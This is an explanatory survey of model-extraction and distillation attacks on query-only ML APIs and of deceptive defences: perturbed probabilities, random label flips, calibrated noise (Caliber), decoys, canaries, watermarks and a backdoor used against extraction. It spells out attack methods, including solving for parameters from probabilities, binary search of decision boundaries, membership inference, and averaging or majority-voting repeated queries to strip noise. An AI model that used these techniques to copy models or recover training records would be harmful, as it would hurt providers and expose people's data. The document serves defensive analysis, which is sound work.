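# Misleading attackers who query a model with altered outputs and planted synthetic data, and what it costs ordinary users

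## What an attacker learns from queries and how a provider can mislead it

Many companies sell the use of a machine-learning model without handing over the model itself. In each query, a customer sends an input through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's answer. The model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data stay with the provider, but every answer reveals a little about both. Someone who collects enough answers can build a copy of the model, find out whose records were used to train it, or work out inputs that it gets wrong.

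Providers can respond by verifying customers, capping the number of queries or watching for suspicious accounts. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of the field, sorts defences into those that detect an attack and those that prevent it. In some defences, the provider keeps answering but deceives the attacker by changing some of the answers or planting false data for the attacker to collect. Because a provider seldom knows for certain who is asking, honest customers may get the altered answers too.

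### What a query returns

The simplest answer is a label. A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, might look at a photograph of a mole and return "harmless". Most classifiers compute more than that. They give each possible label a raw score, or logit, and then turn the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for "harmless", "atypical" and "melanoma" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The formula turns them into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, which sum to one. This list is the probability vector, and the label is the class with the highest probability. A decade ago, providers routinely returned the whole vector. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the prediction services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision probabilities along with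 the label.

A language model repeatedly calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, but the customer mostly sees only the finished text. Many newer models also write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. Providers usually hide the exact wording of these steps. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the company's users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's interactions with tools.

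OpenAI hides the exact trace because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out. How much an attacker gains from the trace is less clear, because the output customers see already contains much of what an attacker wants. OpenAI trained two versions of the same model on another model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, one with the exact traces and the other with only what a customer sees. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish news report on the study, the version trained on exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other version did better with less computation.

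### Four steps to a copy

Model extraction, also called model stealing, means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Researchers call the copy a surrogate, a clone or a student. For language models, the usual term is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distillation is a form of extraction when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it.

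The attacker first chooses which queries to send. It rarely has the target model's training data, but it may not need them. In the Knockoff Nets attack, which *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examines, the attacker does not know the target's design, its training data or even what its labels mean. It sends pictures sampled from ImageNet, a large public collection. Other attackers generate artificial inputs from scratch. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) estimates that they need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets.

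An attacker targeting a language model writes prompts around the skill it wants to copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several patterns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on unauthorised distillation. An attacker can ask for worked reasoning on hard science problems, submit a draft chain of reasoning for the model to improve, or have the model grade an answer and explain its grading in full.

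Next the attacker collects the answers, storing each input together with what came back. The richer the answer, the fewer it needs. Tramèr and colleagues showed this most plainly with logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes the probability of a "yes" from $d$ input features:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

This rearranges to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$. Each answer gives one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters, so $d+1$ answers are generally enough to solve for them. With a single feature, two queries are enough. If the input 0 returns 0.50, then $\beta$ is 0, and if the input 1 returns 0.73, then $w$ is about 1. The researchers tried the method on a handwritten-digit model they had trained in their own account on Amazon's service. After 650 queries and 70 seconds, they had a copy that matched the target on every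 input they tested. When a service returned only labels, they still reached agreement above 99% for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Larger models do not yield to algebra, so the attacker trains the copy by trial and correction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, write the task as

$$M' = \arg\min_{M'\in\mathcal{H}} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{L}(M'(x),\,y)$$

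Here $D$ is the set of collected queries $x$ and answers $y$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the range of models the attacker could train, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much the copy's answer differs from the target's. Training adjusts the copy's parameters in small steps that reduce the total loss. The attacker can fine-tune a smaller pretrained model on the answers instead of training one from scratch.

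Finally, the attacker gives both models inputs that were not used in training and counts how often they agree. Agreement is different from correctness, since a perfect copy repeats the target's mistakes. A copy can also match the target well on inputs resembling the training data and poorly on others, so Tramèr and colleagues compared their models once on inputs of that kind and once on inputs drawn uniformly at random from everything the target accepts.

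Researchers who test a defence carry out all four steps themselves, and their choices can favour either the attacker or the defender. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026), for example, 60% of each dataset is used to train the target, 20% goes to the attacker and 20% is kept for testing. The attacker therefore has inputs from the same dataset as the target's training data, an advantage that an outsider sending ImageNet pictures lacks.

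In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Moonshot AI, one of the six, has denied developing its models through distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published logs or training data to establish the most recent allegations.

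### Finding training members and fooling the model

An attacker may query a model to learn about its training data instead of copying the model. In membership inference, the attacker already holds someone's record and wants to know whether the provider trained the target model on it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and the probability vector shows this confidence. Language models can leak training data more directly, by reproducing memorised passages. Zhao and colleagues report that rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is the most exposed.

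Other attackers want inputs that fool the model. A spammer facing a filter can change a message one word at a time, watch the spam score, and keep each change that lowers it. Or the spammer can build a copy of the filter, search for a message that gets past the copy, and send only that message to the real filter.

Such a copy can be crude. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, notes that attackers who clone a model in order to fool it try only to approximate its decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, and that their clones classify much less accurately than those built to replace the model. A provider that makes copies less accurate therefore cannot assume that it has also stopped people from fooling the model.

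Extracting a model can help an attacker carry out the other two attacks, because a good copy can be queried without limit, free of charge and without the provider seeing the queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes several such links between attacks, including using an extracted model to recover training data.

### Why an altered answer can hurt an attacker more than a user

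All the deceptive defences depend on attackers using answers differently from ordinary users. An ordinary user acts on one answer at a time, and often on only part of it, while an attacker trains on many answers or searches through them, and uses detail that the user ignores.

The true probabilities for the mole are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, but the provider could return 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02 instead. A user who wants the label still reads "harmless". An attacker who trains on the full vector teaches its copy that a mole like this one is almost never melanoma. If the provider distorts thousands of answers similarly, the errors can make the copy inaccurate.

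Users and attackers also tend to send different queries. The attacker with its ImageNet pictures sends a mole classifier photographs of dogs and lorries. These queries are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the classifier was built to handle, so a provider can answer them wrongly with little harm to dermatologists. With language models, the difference appears across many queries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

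The asymmetry is only a tendency, and it does not hold for users who need the same detail as the attacker. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose melanoma probability is above 0.05. It would refer a patient on the true figure of 0.10 but send the same patient home on the altered figure of 0.02. The label is the same in both cases, so a provider who counted only correct labels would record no loss. Users also need accurate probabilities if they set a threshold, weigh the harm an error would do or combine several models' scores.

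Requests for full reasoning raise the same problem. A student may want every step of a proof, and an engineer may need to see why a model rejected a design. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each of the methods it lists also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. Researchers, for example, use language models to grade other models and need the grading explained. Attackers also make detection harder on purpose. Anthropic describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

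Deception works best against attackers who need many answers, but some need only a few. An attacker can recover a one-feature logistic regression with two queries. To test whether a person's record was in the training data, an attacker may need only one answer, which makes them hard to tell from an ordinary user.

### Altered outputs and planted data

Output perturbation is a deliberate change to a model's answer before the provider returns it. For a probability vector the provider can set a perturbation budget, written ε, as the largest change it will allow. One common yardstick is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes:

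$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - p'_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The mole's vector changes by ½(0 + 0.08 + 0.08), or 0.08, so a budget that seems strict still allows enough change to hide the clinic's warning.

Changing a score does not necessarily spoil a copy either. If the provider in the one-feature example returned 0.88 for the input 1 instead of 0.73, the attacker would calculate a $w$ of about 2. The copy would be overconfident but would still put every input on the correct side of the line. The provider therefore has to choose changes that mislead the copy's training. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which proposes an attack, describes two early defenses that try to do this. Prediction poisoning alters the probabilities so that each answer pushes the copy's parameters in a direction as different as possible from the one the true answer would give. Adaptive misinformation returns incorrect predictions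 for out-of-distribution queries and is meant to leave other answers unchanged, but the defended model's own accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, fell from 91.56% to 85.14% at the strongest setting reported.

Text has no equally natural ε. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the measures American agencies suggest against suspected distillers. A provider can vary its responses, limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct information by a different path, or make the style inconsistent. Most of these measures leave the facts of an answer intact, but a wrongly suspected customer could still get shallower help and would have no way of knowing why.

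Synthetic data injection places made-up material where an attacker will collect it. A provider can return decoys, false material that enters the training data for the attacker's copy of the model and makes the copy worse. The provider might also plant something in the target model itself. Wang and Luan cite a 2025 experiment in which a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular trigger sets off, made later extraction less effective.

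A provider may instead want only to prove the theft. It can plant a fake record, such as a fictitious customer, or watermark its outputs with a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. If the record or pattern later turns up in a rival's product, the provider has evidence for a complaint or lawsuit. Neither makes the rival's copy work any worse, and they provide evidence only if the copy has absorbed them. Zhao and colleagues describe work in which researchers inserted distinctive strings, called canaries, into training data, and models leaked a string more often if it appeared more often in the data. A fictitious customer who appears once among millions of records may leave no trace in the copy, but may still turn up when an honest employee searches the database.

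## Measuring the attacker's extra effort and the users' loss

Before choosing a defence, a provider needs to know how much it would hinder an attacker and how much it would harm ordinary users. Researchers have no agreed way to measure either. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no measure of success that every paper reported.

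### How good the copy is

Copy accuracy is the share of test questions that the copy answers correctly. Agreement, which researchers usually call fidelity, is the share on which the copy gives the same answer as the target model, right or wrong. For $N$ test inputs:

$$\text{copy accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \hat f(x_i)=y_i}{N} \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } \hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)}{N}$$

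Here $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ is the copy and $y_i$ is the correct label.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two measures, accuracy and agreement with the target, conflict whenever the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target gets 90 of 100 questions right. A copy that repeats every answer has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement. A copy that corrects five of the mistakes and repeats the other answers has 95% accuracy but only 95% agreement.

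A rival who wants to sell the copy cares mostly about its accuracy. An attacker who wants inputs that fool the target needs the copy to agree with it, because an input that fools the copy is more likely to fool the target if both models make the same mistakes. Researchers sometimes measure this directly, as the share of inputs fooling the copy that also fool the target. Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that did so, but the largest change allowed to an image varied between papers, from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger changes fool models more easily, so the scores aren't comparable.

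Copy accuracy also means little without the copy's accuracy before the attack. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that adds random noise to a model's scores. One of the copies was a small language model that answered 64.2% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly before it saw any of the target's answers. Training on the target's true scores raised this to 67.8%, while training on heavily altered scores lowered it from 64.2% to 62.9%. The attacker facing altered scores would have done better to keep the original model and send no queries, but a reader who saw only the 62.9% might think the defence had barely worked. Of the 47 papers reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues, 29 did not state whether the copy began as a pretrained model.

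### A less accurate copy or a more expensive one

Most evaluations fix the number of queries, train one copy with the defence on and another with it off, and report the difference in accuracy. A provider often needs the answer to another question: how many queries would the attacker now need to get a copy of a given accuracy? If $Q(a)$ is the smallest number of queries that produces a copy with accuracy $a$, the defence multiplies the attacker's cost by

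$$R(a) = \frac{Q_{\text{defended}}(a)}{Q_{\text{undefended}}(a)}$$

The *Caliber* experiments show how much a defence's measured effect can depend on whether the attacker repeats queries. With one query per image, a copy of an image classifier reached 60.5% accuracy without the defence and 50.0% with it. Wang and colleagues then sent each image several times and averaged the answers, which cancels out some of the noise. The copy's accuracy rose to 54.3% with two queries per image, 56.9% with four, 59.2% with eight and 60.4% with sixteen. The defence therefore either lowered the copy's accuracy by about ten points or forced the attacker to send about sixteen times as many queries. The attacker had 25,000 images, so at an assumed $1 per thousand queries, the bill would rise from $25 to $400, which would not deter a company.

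The researchers also tried fixing the noise for each image, so that a repeated query returned exactly the same answer. A copy trained on sixteen repeats reached only 50.3%. At one query per image the two versions of the defence look identical, but with fixed noise the attacker has to find many slightly different versions of every image.

*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) makes the same point mathematically, by studying how quickly a copy's expected squared error shrinks as the number of queries $n$ grows. If the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-r}$, halving it takes $2^{1/r}$ times as many queries. For one common type of copy and a target with two input features, independent noise gives $r = 1/2$, so the attacker needs four times as many queries to halve the error. Noise that is correlated across queries can make $r$ much smaller, and if $r$ were 0.1, the attacker would need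 1,024 times as many.

A defence can also increase the attacker's effort without making the copy less accurate. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes that users' computers solve a puzzle before users can read each answer, with harder puzzles for accounts that seem to be extracting more information. Because the answers are genuine, a test with a fixed number of queries would show no benefit, even though the attacker might need far more computation.

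Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, the maximum researchers allowed an attack, from the number of queries the attack needed. That number may be much smaller, because the copy can stop improving before the budget is used up. They also suggest comparing the number of queries with the size of the target's training set. Most of the attacks they reviewed used no more than one query per training example, but attacks that generated artificial images and sent millions of queries used at least 100 per example.

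### What ordinary users lose

User accuracy is the share of ordinary users' queries that still get a correct answer with the defence on. It is important and easy to measure, but it would not reflect harm like the clinic's, where the melanoma warning disappeared even though the label stayed correct.

Suppose a classifier with three labels computes the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the provider returns (0.45, 0.40, 0.15). The first label still has the highest probability, so user accuracy is unchanged. The summed absolute change is

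$$|0.70-0.45| + |0.20-0.40| + |0.10-0.15| = 0.50$$

This sum is twice the total variation distance and is at most 2. A user who acts only on answers with more than 0.60 confidence would have acted on the unaltered answer but cannot use the altered one. If the provider altered every answer this way, it could truthfully report no loss of accuracy even though this user's system would stop working.

Another user might average the scores with those of a second model, whose scores are (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). With the true scores, the average is (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) and the first label wins. With the altered scores, the average is (0.425, 0.45, 0.125), so the user chooses the second label even though the provider's top label is still the first.

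Wang, Yang and Ding allow for such differences by defining the users' loss as an average over $n$ queries:

$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_U\big(f(x_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)\right]$$

Here $\tilde y_i$ is the answer the provider returns, and $\ell_U$ measures the kind of error that matters to the user. In the three-label example, the loss is 0 if $\ell_U$ counts changed labels, 0.50 if it adds up changes in probability, and 1 if it counts answers that fell below the user's threshold. A provider that chooses $\ell_U$ for its users can easily choose one that makes their loss look small.

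Users who rely on probabilities also need them to be calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with 0.70 confidence and 70 are right. If the provider returns them all with 0.45 confidence, 70 are still right, and the stated confidence is now 25 points too low. To measure calibration across a whole test set, researchers commonly sort the answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and average the gaps:

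$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

Measuring calibration alone can also miss a loss to users. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its confident answers and 50% of its doubtful ones, with equally many of each. If the provider returned 0.70 confidence for every answer, the scores would be perfectly calibrated on average, but users could no longer tell which answers to check.

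The surest way to measure the users' loss is to test something users do with the confidence scores. In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) used the scores to detect unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs, which usually get lower confidence. They measured the chance that a random ordinary input gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With their defence on, this chance stayed at 0.8 or above as long as the scores in each answer changed by no more than 0.75 in total. It was always 0.5 when the service returned only labels, because every answer then looks equally certain.

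When a defence alters a language model's outputs, the final answer can be correct even though the text before it is damaged. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that an earlier defence, antidistillation sampling, sometimes produced reasoning that switched languages or contained meaningless fragments before reaching the right answer. They therefore had another language model grade the text for grammar, coherence, readability and repetition. They also checked 50 reasoning traces from each defence and found valid reasoning in 36 from their own and 31 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did not check undefended traces, so the results don't show how much either defence reduced the valid reasoning users received.

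In the same tests, antidistillation sampling also added delay, taking 89.2 seconds to process a batch of 64 prompts, compared with 25.8 seconds for the undefended model. Its peak memory use was nearly twice as high.

An average can hide users who lose much more than others. At the *Caliber* setting where the target lost about a quarter of its correct answers, noise changed the label on 39.1% of exam questions. It changed 59.8% of labels among the fifth of questions where the target's top two scores were closest, compared with about 34% among the rest. Customers who send mostly difficult cases would therefore be affected most, and they may be the ones who need the model most. If a provider alters answers only for suspected attackers, it also has to report the loss for customers it wrongly suspects, because an average over all customers would make their loss look tiny.

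### Drawing and reading the trade-off curve

Researchers plot the accuracy of the attacker's copy on the vertical axis against a measure of user loss on the horizontal axis. They run the defence at several strengths, train a new copy at each, and join the points. With a good defence, the curve drops steeply near the left edge, where users have lost little.

The plot needs two baselines: an undefended model, which has no user loss, and a service that returns only labels. Tang and colleagues tested both on a bird species classifier, as well as ModelGuard-S, a defence that returns the same scores for groups of similar answers. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy from any of their attacks.

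| What the provider returns | User accuracy | Largest summed change | Best copy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 82.19% | 0 | 71.28% |
| ModelGuard-S | 82.19% | 1.00 | 55.56% |
| Label only | 82.19% | 1.99 | 53.33% |

ModelGuard-S achieved most of the protection of a label-only service with about half the maximum change. If the horizontal axis showed user accuracy instead, all three points would lie on one vertical line, and the label-only service would look best even though it gives users no probabilities.

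A defence that never changes the label cannot push a copy's accuracy below the label-only baseline, because an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the labels. On CIFAR10, which has only ten categories, the best copy reached 87.86% accuracy against the undefended model and 86.16% against the label-only service. A provider that measured both accuracies first would know that altering the scores could lower the copy's accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

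On that dataset and two others, Tang and colleagues report copy accuracy 0.6 to 1.5 points lower for ModelGuard-S than for the label-only service. An attacker could close these gaps by discarding the scores and repeating the best attack on labels, so they probably reflect attacks that the researchers did not try.

The choice of attack can change the whole curve. ModelGuard-W, another version of the same defence, cut copy accuracy from 83.00% to 56.02% against a simple attack on a classifier of everyday objects, but copy accuracy was 80.83% when the attacker estimated the true scores first. Each point on the curve should therefore show the best copy from several attacks, all with the same number of queries.

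The horizontal axis can also be misleading, because Tang and colleagues plot the largest change to any answer, and a typical change may be much smaller. Returning only the label turns both (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.99, 0.01, 0) into (1, 0, 0), but the summed change is 0.60 for the first and 0.02 for the second. A provider whose model is usually very confident should also look at the average change.

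Language models have no exact equivalent of the label-only service. Dao and colleagues instead compare defences with ordinary sampling at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its words, so this comparison shows whether a defence does better than just adding randomness. When the target answered about 79–80% of school mathematics problems correctly, copies scored 50.8% under antidistillation sampling and 47.7% under Dao and colleagues' defence. They ran this experiment three times and plotted the variation, which matters because the gap is only about three points.

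### What published evaluations report

Label accuracy is the most familiar measure of users' loss. *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) reported that the copy's accuracy fell by 20% or more while the protected model's accuracy stayed "almost intact". Later work on classifiers often also reported the summed change in probabilities, as *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* did in 2023. Tang and colleagues also tested a use of the scores and measured response times, but their main results do not cover calibration or show which users lose most.

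The *Caliber* paper examines difficult inputs separately and reports that customers who use full scores are affected at much milder settings than those who read only labels. But it measures user loss mainly by label accuracy, so it does not show how many decisions would change for customers who use full scores.

These evaluations use public test sets, which contain no information about the thresholds that a provider's customers apply. With the customers' permission, a provider could rerun a sample of their past queries with the defence on and count how many decisions change.

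## Rounding, withholding and adding random noise to scores

The simplest defences remove detail from every answer or add random errors to it. A provider can use them without retraining its model or guessing which customers are attackers.

### Rounding scores or returning fewer of them

An attacker can copy a logistic regression model by collecting one equation of the form $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta$ for each unknown parameter. In their 2016 tests, Tramèr and colleagues copied such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. They also tested whether rounding the probability $p$ would stop such attacks.

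Rounding makes each equation slightly wrong. Suppose a model has one feature, with $w = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so that the input 1 gives $p = 0.7311$. If the provider rounds this to 0.73, the attacker calculates $w$ as 0.995. If it rounds to 0.7, the attacker gets 0.85. Both copies still give every input the right label, although the second understates the model's confidence. The equation has no solution only when the provider rounds to a whole number, because $\ln\frac{1}{0}$ has no finite value.

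Tramèr and colleagues found much the same with classifiers that had several labels. Rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. Rounding was a better defense for decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions. The attack on trees used each confidence score to identify the endpoint an input had reached, and rounding gave different endpoints the same score. Rounding to three or four decimals made the attack much weaker on most of the trees.

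Neural networks are harder to protect by rounding scores. *ES Attack* (2020), which describes an attack using artificial inputs, reports that rounding to two decimals did not hinder copying, and the best copies became slightly more accurate on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack, but when scores were rounded to whole numbers, the copy was still over 80% accurate.

Two decimal places are enough for most users, but rounding to one can hurt those who act on small probabilities. A clinic that refers every patient above 0.08 could no longer tell 0.06 from 0.12, since both round to 0.1.

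A provider can also return only the few highest probabilities. Returning two out of three hides nothing, because anyone who sees 0.66 and 0.24 for the mole can subtract to find the 0.10 for melanoma. With 200 labels, an attacker who sees the top two probabilities can't tell how the remainder is divided among the other 198 labels, but still learns the two most likely labels.

### Returning only the label

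Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, tested the extreme case, in which the provider returns only a label and no scores. They attacked six image classifiers with up to 50,000 queries each. In many cases, copies trained on labels were less than 1% less accurate than copies trained on full probability vectors. For the strongest attack, the loss in accuracy was 0.2% on CIFAR10, which has ten categories, but 23.4% on a classifier of 200 bird species.

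The number of categories probably explains much of this difference. An attacker with 50,000 queries gets an average of 5,000 examples per label on CIFAR10 but only 250 per bird species. Scores help compensate for the shortage because they also show which other species each bird resembles. Withholding them can therefore help protect a model with many labels. But its customers lose the same information, and a birdwatcher with a blurred photograph may want the second and third guesses as much as the first.

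An attacker can find a simple model's decision boundary from labels alone. The attacker starts with one input labelled "yes" and another labelled "no", queries the point halfway between them, and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten queries narrow the boundary's position about a thousandfold. With this method, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy a logistic regression model, 50 times as many as when they solved equations. Copying small neural networks with 99% agreement between copy and original took about 108,200 queries, which would have cost about $54 at Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

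An attacker who sees only labels can't tell how confident the target model is, because doubling both $\mathbf{w}$ and $\beta$ in a logistic regression changes its confidence but not its labels. An attacker who only wants correct labels doesn't need this information.

Later attacks needed less information. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) describes one that produces competent copies from labels, without the target's original training data. It also cites theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who concluded that extraction is "inevitable" for a reasonably accurate model, even if the provider randomises its answers.

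### Flipping labels at random

A provider that returns only labels can still return some wrong ones. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations or products bought together. The provider changed 10% of its labels at random. The attacker had only 100 queries, which it spread across different kinds of item.

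On five datasets, the flips lowered the accuracy of the researchers' best copies by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. On the Physics dataset, for example, the copy's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.0%. Because the flips change one label in ten, they would lower the target's accuracy for users much more, from 96.0% to about 86%.

Flips harm the copy less than they harm users because the copy learns from many answers at once. If nine out of ten similar items have the right label, the copy will usually learn that label for all ten, but a user who asks about the tenth item gets a wrong answer. Flips may do more damage when the attacker has very few answers. With ten queries, the copy's accuracy on a dataset of medical papers fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, though results varied by several points between the three runs.

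An attacker can also repeat a query and take the most common label. If there are two labels and the provider flips each answer independently with a probability of 10%, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tried majority voting against a much stronger version of this defence, in which an image classifier returned the right label only about 47% of the time. A copy trained on one answer per image reached 44.9% accuracy, compared with 60.5% when the labels were unaltered. Taking the majority of 64 answers per image raised the copy's accuracy to 56.0%. The defence forced the attacker to send many more queries, but no provider could offer ordinary customers a classifier that is wrong more than half the time.

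### Why averaging removes random noise

A provider can add random noise to the logits before turning them into probabilities, instead of flipping labels directly. The mole's logits were 2.0 for "harmless" and 1.0 for "atypical". Suppose the provider adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each. The difference between them has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8, much larger than the true gap of 1.0. "Atypical" will score higher than "harmless" in about 36% of answers.

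If the provider draws new noise each time, averaging $n$ answers to the same query reduces the noise's standard deviation to

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging over 100 queries reduces the noise from 2 to $2/\sqrt{100} = 0.2$, and the averaged scores then put the two labels in the wrong order only about once in 5,000 attempts. The attacker can do this without seeing the logits, because $\ln(p_1/p_2) = z_1 - z_2$, so it can calculate the gap from each pair of returned probabilities and average the gaps. The attacker pays for 100 queries instead of one, while an ordinary user who asks once gets all of the noise.

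Random noise strong enough to damage a copy also makes the target much less accurate, even when the attacker never repeats a query. In one comparison by Orekondy and colleagues, bringing the copy's accuracy below 70% took so much noise that the target's accuracy fell to 56.4%. Changes computed to harm the copy's training reduced the target's accuracy by only about 1%.

A provider can fix the noise for each input, for example by using a secret key to turn the input into a random seed. The attacker then has to average over near-duplicates, made by changing a few pixels or rewording a question, instead of repeating the same query.

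When a repeated input always gets the same altered scores, an attacker can also try to learn how the service maps inputs to scores. If the provider alters scores by a fixed formula, an attacker may be able to train a model that reverses it. Noise generated from a secret seed has no such pattern, so averaging the scores of near-duplicate inputs is the more promising attack.

### Caliber: matching the noise to the model

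The same amount of noise can change many of one model's answers but few of another's. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 reverses the order of the top two labels 36% of the time if their logits are 1 apart, but only about once in 5,000 times if they are 10 apart. Caliber, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, adjusts the noise to each model so that a provider can choose how much accuracy to give up.

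The provider first runs the model on a set of test inputs and records the gap between the two highest logits for each. The median gap, $S$, sets the scale for the noise:

$$S = \text{median}\big(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}\big) \qquad v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

Next, the provider simulates different noise levels $v$ on the recorded logits and measures the accuracy $A$ at each. To compare models, the researchers rescale accuracy so that 1 is the model's normal accuracy $A_0$ and 0 is random guessing among $K$ labels. They then fit a curve with three adjustable numbers, $v_{50}$, $q$ and $c$:

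$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A - 1/K}{A_0 - 1/K} \qquad \tilde{A}(v) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+(v/v_{50})^{q}}$$

The curve stays nearly flat while the noise is small compared with the gap, then drops steeply. The provider chooses a target accuracy and reads the required noise off the curve:

$$v = v_{50}\left(\frac{1-\tilde{A}}{\tilde{A}-c}\right)^{1/q} \qquad \sigma = S\sqrt{v}$$

Suppose a classifier with 100 labels is normally 64% accurate, and the provider wants to keep three quarters of that, or 48%. The rescaled target is $(0.48-0.01)/(0.64-0.01)$, or about 0.75. If the fitted curve has $v_{50}=1$, $q=2$ and $c=0$, the noise level should be about 0.58. With a median gap of 3.5, the noise should have a standard deviation of about 2.7.

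Wang and colleagues tested this on 34 combinations of model and dataset. When each model had its own curve, the accuracy they obtained differed from the target by an average of 1.1% for image classifiers and 1.4% for language models answering multiple-choice questions. The largest errors were 5.0% and 3.4%. These errors are relative, so a 1.1% error on a 50% target is about half a percentage point.

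A provider with many models can instead fit one curve for a task and measure only $S$ for each new model, but this is less precise. The average error for a model left out of the fitting was 3.7% on CIFAR10, 8.8% on a similar dataset with 100 categories, and 8.2% on the multiple-choice questions. An 8.8% error on a 50% target is more than four percentage points, which customers might notice.

Caliber controls the accuracy of the answers, but the copy's accuracy can fall by a different amount. The researchers trained three kinds of copy on answers from an image classifier with 100 categories, sending each image once:

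| Share of normal accuracy the provider aimed to keep | Accuracy of the answers | ResNet-56 copy | ResNet-110 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no noise) | 64.0% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| 95% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| 85% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| 75% | 47.2% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 51.5% |

At the strongest setting, all three copies were more accurate than the answers they had learned from. The copies lost 9 to 11 points of accuracy, while the answers given to anyone using the service directly lost nearly 17. As with the flipped labels, training had averaged out some of the errors.

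With language models, the defence stopped the two larger copies from improving, but not the smallest. That copy answered 44.1% of questions correctly before the attack, 51.1% after training on unaltered scores and 46.4% after training on the noisiest ones. The service's own accuracy fell from 72.0% to 53.1%.

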